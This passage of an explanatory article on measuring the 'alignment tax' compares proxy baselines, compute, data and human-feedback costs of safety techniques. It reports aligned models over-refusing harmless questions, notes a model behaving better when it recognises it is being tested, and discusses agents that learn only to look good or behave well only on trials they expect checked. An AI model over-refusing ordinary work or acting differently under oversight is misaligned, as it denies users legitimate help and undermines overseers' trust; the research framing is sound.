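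Companies seldom publish even the narrower comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from a helpful-only version in its tests of biological and chemical risk, where refusals would have lowered the finished model's scores. But the helpful-only version came from an earlier point in training. It still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, and Anthropic thought that flaws such as overoptimistic plans might be more pronounced in it. The card's general tests of coding, mathematics and office work cover only the finished model. Even if Anthropic had run those tests on the helpful-only version, the difference in scores would have combined the performance lost to safety training with the performance gained from later training.

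The same card also gives scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical parameters, but Fable has additional safeguards that block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. The standard error of each score was between 1.6 and 2 points, so the gap of 5.1 points is about twice its standard error and probably not due to chance. Because the parameters are identical, the gap measures only how much the extra safeguards lower the score. It doesn't include any ability lost in alignment training, which both versions went through.

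Safeguards can also prevent a model from getting a score. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists scores of 84% to 93% for the previous Mythos on ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, but Fable's safeguards blocked the tasks. An evaluator who averaged only the tests that both versions could take would leave this loss out of the tax.

### A copy with its refusals removed

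Outside researchers can rarely get a helpful-only model, but if a model's parameters have been published, they can use a copy altered so that it seldom refuses. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, used such copies to study whether safety training disadvantages speakers of some languages more than others. Their aligned models were Gemma-3-27B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B.

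Each model and its copy answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks: XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The questions are harmless but sound dangerous, like asking how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a program. GPT-4o translated them from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then compared the two answers to each question and judged only how useful they were. It made every comparison twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time. Yoon and colleagues define the Safety Cost in a language L as

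cost(L) = P(the judge prefers the copy's answer, given language L)

Two equally useful models would get a cost of 50%. A figure below 50% means that, on balance, the judge preferred the aligned model.

| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in the other five languages | Length of the copy's English answers relative to the aligned model's | Points the copy lost on ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
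| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | 0.71 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | 0.96 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.26 | 3.7 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that people consistently give up more for safety when they don't use English. That is true of Gemma and Qwen2.5, but Llama shows almost no difference and Qwen3 shows the reverse. The researchers suggest Qwen3 differs because its safety training often fails to take effect outside English. Their test of harmful requests gives this limited support, since Qwen3 gave unsafe answers 6.7% of the time in English and between 3.5% and 10.2% in the other languages.

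Refusals account for much of the aligned models' disadvantage on the hardest benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard. Gemma refused 22% of its harmless questions in English and 53% in Vietnamese, while its copy refused none. Gemma's measured disadvantage was 24% in English and 54% in Vietnamese. On the other two benchmarks, the aligned models refused only slightly more often than their copies, and the judge usually based its preference on how informative the answers were. For example, when a user asked how to test security cameras, Qwen2.5 listed 10 steps and its copy listed 14, so the judge slightly preferred the copy. None of the missing steps is dangerous, and it isn't clear that safety training contributed to the difference.

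Yoon and colleagues defend their proxy by ruling out the alternatives. Pretrained models often fail to produce a coherent conversation. A helpful-only model would be ideal, but companies keep theirs private and tend to build them for attacking and testing other systems, not as clean baselines. Training a new unaligned version would be too expensive, and because companies don't publish their safety data, nobody could be sure that the absence of that data was the only difference from the aligned version. Their proxy, an altered copy, requires no new training data, so differences between datasets can't affect the result. They did not retrain the copies to repair any damage because that would have reintroduced this problem.

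All four copies did worse than the original models on ordinary multilingual tests. Yoon and colleagues' caption describes these gaps as losses due to safety alignment, but the aligned models scored higher. Gemma's copy lost the most, which may be one reason it did so poorly with the judge. That can't be the only reason, because Qwen3's copy lost nearly as much and the judge preferred it in English.

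Answer length may matter more. The English performance losses in the table rise in the same order as the relative length of the copies' answers. Four models are too few to prove that the judge rewarded length, but the pattern makes it risky to treat 17.5% or 57.4% as a direct measure of the performance lost to safety training.

Some copies were also less unaligned than others. In English, Gemma's copy gave unsafe answers to 84% of harmful requests, but Llama's copy did so for only 30%. On XSTest in English, Llama refused 7% of the questions and its copy refused 8%. Llama's result of about 50% may be partly because the judge was comparing two very similar models.

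The differences between languages are more trustworthy than the figures for each language, because a fault that affects every language equally cancels out in the subtraction. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, Gemma's gap between English and the other languages shrank from 19.3 points to 13.3, and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to 8.0. On 300 ordinary requests unrelated to safety, Gemma's gap was 6.2 points and Qwen2.5's disappeared. When the judge and native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese both picked a winner, they picked the same one 88% to 93% of the time.

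This is decent evidence that safety training affects some languages more than others in two of the four models. But whether an aligned model is competitive depends on how large a disadvantage the training creates, not on how that disadvantage varies between languages, and the proxy is much weaker evidence of its size.

### Twin runs

Training two models that differ only in the alignment technique avoids having to alter a finished one. Yoon and colleagues did this on a small scale to check their proxy. They trained two copies of a pretrained Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, using the same procedure and the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy also learned from another 20,000 ordinary instructions, and the other from 20,000 safety examples in English.

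In English, the judge preferred the unaligned twin 57.9% of the time and the altered copy of Qwen3-32B 57.4% of the time. The average across Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai was 41.6% for the twin and 47.9% for the altered copy. The small models' Korean was too garbled to use. With both methods, the judge preferred the unaligned model most often in English, which suggests that altering the copy didn't create the pattern. The close match in English is probably partly luck, since the models differed in size and training and one of the three benchmarks was different. The results differed in Chinese, with 41.5% for the twin and 55.6% for the copy. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the released model having had more alignment training in Chinese. They had the resources to test only the Qwen3 family, so the check provides no direct evidence about Gemma, where the gap between languages was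 largest.

Tice and colleagues applied the same idea to pretraining. Their baseline model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one), then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and longer text in a stage called midtraining. The aligned version was trained on the same text plus synthetic documents about AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations, which added about 1% to the training data. Both models had the same architecture and the same post-training, which included some ordinary safety training, so the comparison isolates the effect of the added documents.

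Before post-training, the baseline chose the misaligned option in 45% of test scenarios, and the aligned version chose it in 9%. After post-training, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the figures were 34% and 9%. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45%, but only to 47% when the documents were introduced during midtraining or just after it. In the version trained on the documents throughout training, the score on a set of easy science questions dropped from 85% to 74%, while the IFEval score stayed at 62%.

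Tice and colleagues call this a minimal tax, but they trained each version only once. Two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance, and the order of the training text also differed between the baseline and the version that saw the documents throughout. Other researchers had tuned the original mix of web text to do well on several of the seven tests, so adding almost anything to it might lower the scores. A third run with 1% of unrelated synthetic text would show how much of the loss comes from the subject of the documents. Another study of alignment during pretraining, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), found general ability and instruction following comparable to those of its own baseline.

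Benchmark gaps of a few points are hard to interpret. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites an analysis that found 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks highly saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the best models well and can fail to show a real alignment tax.

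Even a twin run requires choosing what to hold equal. Yoon and colleagues replaced ordinary examples with safety examples, so the aligned twin missed some training that the other received, and its score reflects that loss. Tice and colleagues added documents, so the aligned twin received all the training the other did, but used about 1% more data and the compute to process it. The score doesn't include this extra data and compute, so evaluators have to count them separately.

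Twins can share the early part of their training. The versions that first saw the synthetic documents in midtraining started from the same pretrained model as the baseline, so they differed from it only over the last tenth of training. This costs a developer less than training both twins from scratch, and chance differences from the first nine-tenths can't affect the result. But it won't work for a technique that changes all of pretraining.

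Tice and colleagues also count implementation complexity as part of the tax, because developers are more likely to adopt a technique that fits easily into the way they already train models. Adding documents requires no new algorithm or architecture. A technique that took a team of engineers six months to build could have the same benchmark scores, so a twin run would not show the difference in complexity.

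The larger weakness of twin runs is that researchers usually have to use small models and guess what would happen with bigger ones. Experiments by Sun and colleagues show how wrong such guesses can be, although they compare models before and after safety training instead of using twins. Training on example answers lowered the IFEval score by 5.4 points for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 3.3 points for one with 3 billion. Continuing that trend on a logarithmic scale predicts a loss of about 2.4 points at 7 billion, but the actual loss was 7.0. With another method, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the loss shrank steadily across the three sizes, from 6.5 to 2.2 to 1.1 points. A researcher with only the two smaller models could not have known which trend would continue.

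### When the tax changes sign

Suppose a developer has an aligned model that scores 70 on a question-answering test. The pretrained model scored 40. Helpfulness training alone would have raised that to 73, but safety training takes away 3 points. The developer also removes refusals from a copy of the aligned model, which recovers the 3 points but damages the model enough to lose 5. It then trains two small models that differ only in safety training, finds a 1-point gap between them, and assumes the gap would be the same at full size.

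| Proxy baseline | Score | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 40 | −30 |
| Helpful-only model | 73 | 3 |
| Copy without refusals | 68 | −2 |
| Small twins, extrapolated | 71 | 1 |

The aligned model is the same in every row, yet two proxies show a loss and two show a gain. For the first three, the measured tax follows from a simple sum:

measured tax = cost of safety training − usefulness the proxy never learned − damage from making the proxy

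With the pretrained model this is 3 − 33 − 0 = −30, and with the altered copy it is 3 − 0 − 5 = −2. In reality the terms are harder to separate, because training a model to be helpful and safe at the same time may not have the same effect as training for one and then the other.

A negative tax against a pretrained model shows that post-training is worth doing. It doesn't show that safety puts a developer at no disadvantage, because a developer who cared only about sales would do most of that training anyway. A gain is more meaningful when the baseline has had equally good helpfulness training. The small Qwen3 twins come close to this. Outside English, the judge preferred the aligned twin, even though all of its safety examples were in English. But this may be only because those examples were better written than the ordinary instructions they replaced. If so, a developer could get the same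 benefit from better instructions without any safety training.

The measured tax is too low if the proxy is missing usefulness, is damaged, or still has some safety training, as Llama's altered copy did. A loss measured against a weak proxy is therefore better evidence than a gain, as long as nothing else favours the proxy. Qwen3's altered copy did worse than the original on ordinary tests, but the judge still preferred its English answers 57.4% of the time. The twin run also found a loss in English, although the copy's longer answers may have helped it with the judge. Gemma's 17.5% is much weaker evidence that safety training made Gemma more useful, because its altered copy was damaged and gave shorter answers.

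## Matching compute

Two models with the same score may have used very different amounts of compute to achieve it. Developers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is a one-time expense, while inference compute is a new expense with every answer the model produces.

An alignment technique can add to training compute or inference compute. The synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues mixed into pretraining added about 1% to the training data but didn't increase the compute needed for each answer. A second model that checks each answer before the user sees it doesn't change the first model's training, but it adds compute to every answer for as long as people use the product.

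### Buying back lost performance

In Leike's conversion of lost performance into inference compute, an aligned model makes up the loss by writing several answers and keeping the best. Suppose it writes n answers on a fraction q of its tasks. If the answer it would have given anyway is one of the n, then

extra compute = q × (n − 1)

If it makes one attempt, fails, and then writes n new answers, then

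extra compute = q × n

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* applies the first formula to two answers on every task, which gives 100%, and the second to four answers on a tenth of tasks, which gives 40%. Applied to both examples, the first formula gives 100% and 30%, and the second gives 200% and 40%.

The quantity q is a share of compute, not of tasks, and the difference matters. Suppose the hardest tenth of a company's tasks are also the longest and use half its inference compute. Three extra answers to each of them would add 150% to that compute, not the 30% that counting tasks would suggest. Choosing the best answer also takes resources. Running four candidate programs through a set of tests takes very little compute, but to choose between four legal memos, a company needs a person or another model to read them all.

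The measured loss also depends on how much compute an evaluator allows. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows that raising the compute limit for an agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself) changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. An aligned agent might do the same work as an unaligned one but use 20% more compute because it keeps checking that it has permission. Under a tight limit, it would run out of compute before finishing and score much worse. If the limit were generous, both agents would finish with equal scores, and the extra 20% wouldn't show in the results unless the evaluator also reported how much compute each agent used.

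### How expected use changes the verdict

To add training and inference together, a developer has to predict how much people will use the model. Suppose method A adds 20% to training compute, and method B adds 5% to inference compute. Write u for the model's lifetime inference compute divided by its training compute. As a share of everything the unaligned model would use,

overhead of A = 20% / (1 + u)

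overhead of B = 5% × u / (1 + u)

| Lifetime inference compute relative to training | Overhead of A | Overhead of B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 2.5% |
| 4 times as much | 4% | 4% |
| 9 times as much | 2% | 4.5% |

With a tolerance of 3%, only B is competitive for a lightly used model, only A for a heavily used one, and neither at the break-even point. A developer has to choose between them before release, and will have chosen badly if customers move to a newer model sooner than it expected.

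Whoever pays for the compute may care about only one of the two stages. A company that publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download pays for training, but other people pay for most of the use. It therefore has a reason to prefer B even if A would use less compute overall.

Training and inference also overlap, because the model has to write many answers during reinforcement learning. If B increases the compute needed for each answer by 5%, it increases the compute for this part of training by 5% too. Suppose that writing answers accounts for half of all training compute. B then adds 2.5% to training compute as well as 5% to inference compute, and its overhead for the lightly used model rises from 2.5% to 3.75%, above the 3% tolerance.

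Epoch AI notes in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that different stages of training turn compute into capability at different rates, and reasoning training is the clearest example. Two models can therefore have the same total training compute and still not be fairly matched. If a developer frees compute for alignment training by cutting 1% of its total compute from reasoning training, the model may lose much more capability than if the same amount had come from pretraining.

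### ARC's exact definition for a narrower problem

ARC, the group behind the vault example, defines competitiveness much more precisely. Its *Competing with sampling* applies the definition to one step in a plan for training safe AI. A developer builds a detector that labels each of a model's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The developer then searches for inputs likely to cause a catastrophe and trains the model to behave better on them. This requires an estimate of how often the model fails on a given set of inputs. The obvious method is to run the model on random inputs and average the labels, but if the model fails once in a billion runs, a million runs will probably contain no failures.

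ARC hopes to do better by using the model's internal structure. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and the structure of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10^−18. Estimating that by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately and multiplying the results would take about three million.

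ARC's matching sampling principle compares any such method with random sampling. Write M(c, x) for the number that the model and detector together produce from a context c and a random input x. The aim is to estimate the average over x for a given c. Sampling 1/ε² inputs takes 1/ε² runs of the network, and its expected squared error is ε² times the variance of M. With ε = 0.01, for example, sampling takes 10,000 runs. The principle states that every type of network has an estimator G which, with suitable advice about the particular network, meets two conditions:

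time taken by G ≤ K × (time for one run) / ε²

average over c of (G − true average)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M

Here K is a constant that does not depend on ε. The four parts of the competitiveness claim are the baseline (random sampling), the performance measure (mean squared error), the resource (computing time), and the tolerance (zero for error and a factor of K for time). ARC sets no upper limit on K, so an estimator that always took 50 times as long as sampling would still qualify.

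The advice describes the network's structure, and its length can be at most proportional to the number of parameters. ARC includes the context c because otherwise the advice could just contain the answer. There are too many possible contexts for the advice to contain an answer for each.

ARC adds a third condition, that the estimator must be "mechanistic", but has no formal definition of the term. Roughly, the estimator has to work out the average from how the network operates, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis of a network gives an estimated average of 0, but 100 of the 2^n possible inputs are tested and all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the pattern would give 100/2^n, which is almost 0. This is a strange estimate if the 100 inputs are typical, but the condition is useful when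 a model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere.

An estimator is useful only if someone can find the advice. In another version of the principle, a second algorithm builds up the advice while the network trains, and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If finding the advice takes as long as training, ARC calls this a tax of 100%, and considers it small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. That may well be right, but a 100% tax doesn't meet Christiano's 2017 standard, which requires the overhead's share of the total to shrink towards zero. The constant could also be larger than one, which would make the tax more than 100%.

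### What beating sampling has and hasn't shown

ARC has met its own standard for one kind of network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* is about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer of artificial neurons feeds into the next. The weights are random, so the networks have learned nothing, and the task is to estimate their average output on random inputs. ARC's algorithm does this without running the network, by starting with the known distribution of the inputs and calculating summary statistics, such as averages, variances and correlations, for each layer in turn.

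To reach an error of about ε on a network with n neurons in each layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while ARC's algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². In theory, this makes ARC's algorithm n times faster when the required accuracy is high enough that sampling would need at least roughly n² runs. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's best algorithms beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases using less than a hundredth as many operations. They also sometimes estimated, with an error below 30%, probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with a similar budget.

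However, the algorithms often took more wall-clock time than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise them for its hardware. The same algorithm can therefore count as competitive when compute is measured in operations but not when it is measured in running time. Better software would probably narrow this gap, though the algorithms also become less efficient as networks get deeper.

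Trained networks are much harder. Training creates patterns among many neurons at once, and an algorithm that tracks only the simplest statistics can miss them. ARC proposes giving the algorithm advice that identifies the important patterns. A second algorithm would update this advice after every training step. ARC has made partial progress on networks with a single very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer of weights is trained. But an ARC researcher writes in a later overview of the organization's work that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

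Even complete success wouldn't show that aligned AI can match unaligned AI. A developer who ignores the risk of catastrophe uses no compute to estimate its probability, so all the compute an aligned developer uses for the estimate is overhead. Suppose sampling needs ten billion runs to measure a rare failure, and a better method uses a hundredth as much compute. Each estimate still takes as much compute as 100 million runs, and training would need many estimates. ARC expects much larger savings in highly structured networks, as in the example with three conditions, but nobody has demonstrated them in a trained model of useful size.

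The finished model might also perform worse. ARC notes that training against estimates of rare disasters could make a network use capacity to avoid them, leaving less for other abilities. To test whether the whole approach is competitive, someone would have to do a twin run and count the compute for the estimator and the advice.

### A technique with a very large overhead

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are an example of a technique that falls far short of this standard. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each neuron has many connections and it is hard to work out what any of them does. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step.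 In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

Gao and colleagues then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model that predicted text equally well. The part that closes quotations has just nine connections, and the researchers could explain every step. Because one model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging over all the preceding text, they correctly predicted that it would make mistakes on very long lists. Dense models also made mistakes on these lists.

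The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability. This applies to both training and inference, so the ratio stays in that range however much people use the model. If the same ratio held for larger models, a sparse version of a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train would need 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP.

Some of this compute penalty is probably avoidable, because many neurons stop doing anything useful during training and better software could skip more of the multiplications by zero. But Gao and colleagues think sparse networks are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), studies what single weights do in the sparse models rather than how to make the models more efficient, so it doesn't change the published penalty.

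Sparsity makes a model easier to inspect, but it doesn't make the model aligned. A developer would still have to find and remove any bad behaviour, so the extra compute is only part of the extra resources that an aligned system built this way would need.

A more promising use is to keep the dense model and train a sparse one to explain it. Gao and colleagues connected the two with "bridges", which translate each model's internal activity into the other's at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect. Both results are preliminary and come from a four-layer model.

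Customers would still use the dense model, so the sparse explanation would add no inference compute, much like the reporter that Christiano and colleagues attach to an unchanged predictor. The researchers suggest saving more compute by explaining only important behaviour, such as deception. Suppose a dense model would need 0.1% of its training compute to learn about a narrow set of such cases. If the sparse explanation needed 100 times as much compute to learn the same cases, it would add 10% to training compute. At 1,000 times, it would double training compute. A technique that needs too much compute to replace the baseline could therefore be practical as an addition to it, if a narrow explanation is enough.

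### Why old operation counts mislead

Gao and colleagues trained their sparse and dense models in the same period, but often the only available baseline is an older model or a rival's. Raw operation counts are then a poor basis for comparison, because improving algorithms let the same number of operations produce a better model each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses benchmark scores to estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

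Suppose an aligned model from this year and an unaligned one from last year reach the same score, and each took 100 units of compute to train. If algorithms became six times more efficient over that year, an unaligned model built with this year's methods would have needed only about 17 units. The aligned model's overhead is therefore 500%, although a comparison with last year's model would put it at zero.

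Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the number of operations by the improvement in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this improvement as the compute-equivalent gain. If an old algorithm needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new one needs C/f, the gain is f. In the example, f is 6, so the aligned model had 600 units of effective compute by last year's standard but did only as well as a model with 100.

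Adding an alignment technique also changes the algorithm, so one can describe it in the same way, with a gain below 1 if it makes training less efficient:

overhead = 1/f − 1

If f is 0.8, the overhead is 25%. For the sparse transformers, f is between 0.001 and 0.01. A same-ingredients baseline doesn't need the correction for date, because both systems use the same algorithms apart from the alignment technique.

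The correction is complicated because f can depend on how much compute a developer uses. An earlier study estimated that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period. They could account for less than a tenfold gain, and estimated that inventions they had not tested would contribute a further factor of less than ten. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying the improvements measured one at a time predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times, while the actual gain was 7.9 times.

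Most of the missing efficiency seems to come from inventions that help large models more than small ones. The biggest was the transformer, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The trend suggests a factor of about 77 at the scale of leading models in 2017. But four later improvements to the transformer gave about the same small gain at every size tested.

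So some gains measured at small scale stay the same at large scale, while others grow. The evidence is limited, because the models had only 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the larger figures are extrapolations. Even with those extrapolations, Gundlach and colleagues can explain only a 3,360-fold gain, leaving a factor of six or seven unexplained.

An effective compute figure also depends on which older algorithm serves as the baseline. If nobody invented anything for five years but developers trained larger transformers every year, each new model would show a larger efficiency gain than the last when measured against an LSTM of matching ability, but no gain when measured against the previous year's transformer. Laboratories therefore need to state the baseline with each figure, and two that chose different baselines can't compare their figures directly.

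*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how a single company could calculate two different gains. The company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the gain is about 3.3. But if it had used only 10^25 FLOP with the 2026 algorithms, the 2025 algorithms might have matched the result with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5. The 3.3 is the right figure for comparing two full-size models, but anyone using a small proxy needs a gain measured at the proxy's own scale. An alignment technique's f can also vary with scale, which is another reason to be careful with an overhead measured on small twins.

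### Compute, loss and capability

Internal measurements from Anthropic suggest that compute has become a weak guide to how capable a model is. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published them in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining.

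*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account of the essay published by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports Kaplan's view that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this figure includes post-training. A reply there points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of the models. Nobody outside Anthropic can therefore use it to calculate a particular model's overhead.

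The same problem affects laws that base oversight of models on raw compute. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and as algorithms improve, more of the strongest models will fall below it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June.

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies also need it for experiments and for generating training data. An overhead based only on the final training run omits the experiments. If a laboratory tried an alignment technique 50 times on smaller models before it worked, those attempts also used compute, although the laboratory can spread that compute over every later model that uses the technique.

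Kaplan's figures show why matching models by pretraining loss and ignoring operations can fail. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but reinforcement learning made o3 far more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. 机器之心 reports that the evaluator METR found that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a similar acceleration in their capability scores.

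Most alignment training happens after pretraining, so two models that differ only in their alignment training have the same pretraining loss. By this measure, their alignment tax would always be zero. Loss is more useful for techniques that change pretraining, and Gao and colleagues used it to match their sparse and dense models. But models with equal loss might not benefit equally from reinforcement learning, so the compute penalty for a finished sparse assistant could be above or below the range of 100 to 1,000 times.

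The division of compute between stages may also affect how well alignment training works. Kaplan compared four Claude models that had gone through the same round of post-training. In an automated audit, misalignment scores fell with each increase in model size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. If the pattern is real, a developer with a stronger pretrained model would need less alignment training to reach a given standard, and an overhead measured on a weaker model would be too high an estimate for the stronger one.

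## Matching data and human labour

An alignment technique that adds almost nothing to training compute may still need a lot of data, and some data is far more expensive than the rest. Most of a language model's training data is text that people wrote for their own reasons and developers collected in bulk. Alignment training also uses human judgements that people must produce specifically for it. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) puts this feedback at tens of millions of tokens, compared with trillions for pretraining. A technique that doubled the human feedback would therefore double the cost of human raters while adding only about a thousandth of 1% to the total number of tokens.

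The price of a judgement varies widely. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts assessed AI-written reports, spreadsheets and other professional work for OpenAI. Each assessment took 109 minutes on average, worth about $86 at median wages. *JudgeLM* (2023) puts the cost of 100,000 GPT-4 judgements at about $4,000, or four cents each. The expert assessments cost roughly 2,000 times as much, but the jobs were very different, so this ratio overstates what a developer would save by replacing people with AI. Still, a comparison "at equal data" means little unless it specifies who or what made the judgements.

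Suppose an unaligned model scores 80 after training with 100 units of compute and 20,000 human judgements about which answers are more useful. An aligned model counts as competitive if it scores within 2 points of that. Method P uses extra compute to learn more from each judgement, while method Q uses extra judgements to make up for a lack of compute.

| What is equal | Method P's score | Method Q's score |
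|---|---|---|
| 20,000 judgements, any amount of compute | 79 | 71 |
| 100 units of compute, any number of judgements | 72 | 79 |

Method P passes at equal data but fails at equal compute, and method Q does the reverse. If both resources have to be equal, both methods fail, because adding a second limit can't raise either score.

Saving labels doesn't always take more compute. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model with fewer than 20,000 labels and matched the result of ordinary training with 200,000. Their method updates the model after every 64 labels and collects labels where its prediction of the rater's preference is uncertain. The training procedure it builds on generates 32 answers per label, compared with four in ordinary training, but with a tenth as many labels, the total would fall from about 800,000 answers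 to 640,000.

The rater in these experiments was another AI model trained on human feedback, and real people may be less consistent. A developer who cares only about usefulness could also adopt the method. This would reduce the labels needed for both the aligned system and the baseline, so the overhead might not change.

### How much of the data needs human feedback

In *AI control on the cheap*, a post archived on Arbital, Christiano argues that labour-intensive feedback needs to cover only a fraction of the training data. He compares an agent trained on an overseer's approval, A, with an unaligned agent trained on an easily measured reward, R, such as the money it earns. To work out A, the overseer might spend several hours, and ask AI assistants hundreds of questions, evaluating a decision that took the agent a minute.

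The aligned agent therefore receives R on every trial. On a random fraction ε of trials, the overseer also works out A, and the agent receives an extra reward of (A − R)/ε. Its average reward is

R + ε × (A − R)/ε = A

so it learns from the overseer's approval even though the overseer sees few of its decisions. The remaining trials serve as "unlabelled" data, from which the agent can still learn how the world works. Human feedback only has to teach it the difference between doing a task and doing it the way people want. Christiano hopes the overhead would then be a modest fixed amount that doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task or the ability of the AI. There would be no overhead in use, because the overseer is needed only for training.

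The average is exact, but the individual rewards can be very noisy. If A and R differ by d, the correction has a standard deviation of d√((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 10d when ε is 1%. R must therefore predict approval well most of the time. Where it doesn't, Christiano suggests training a model to predict A and using its prediction in place of R. He thinks ε could then be about as small as the predictor's typical error.

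Evaluating even a small fraction of decisions may take too much time. If an evaluation takes three hours and a decision takes one minute, checking 1% of decisions adds an average of 1.8 minutes to each, an overhead of 180%. To keep the overhead to 10%, the overseer could check only one decision in 1,800.

The argument also depends on the quality of the oversight. Approval has to reflect everything people value, as far as the agent can tell, or the agent will learn only to look good, as in the vault example. The agent must not know in advance which trials the overseer will check, or it could behave well only on those. Rare disasters are also hard to catch. If an agent does something terrible once in 10,000 trials and the overseer checks 1% of them, the overseer will see about one case per million trials. Christiano accepts that the need to handle adversarial errors limits how small ε can be.

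*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea on two public sets of human preferences. A language model labels all the data, and a reward model learns from those labels. Where the reward model's scores contradict a label it was trained on, the label is probably wrong. The method reverses the most suspicious labels automatically, sends the next most suspicious to people, and repeats the process. With people labelling only 6–7% of the data, the method reached about the same accuracy as full human labelling.

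This gives some support to Christiano's claim that a fraction is enough, but the method chooses what people check instead of picking trials at random. It also assumes that the language model has a basic grasp of the task. If the model makes the same mistake everywhere, the reward model will learn the mistake too and fail to flag it. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the labels that look most reliable, with the sample making up less than 0.1% of the data.

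### Training without human labels

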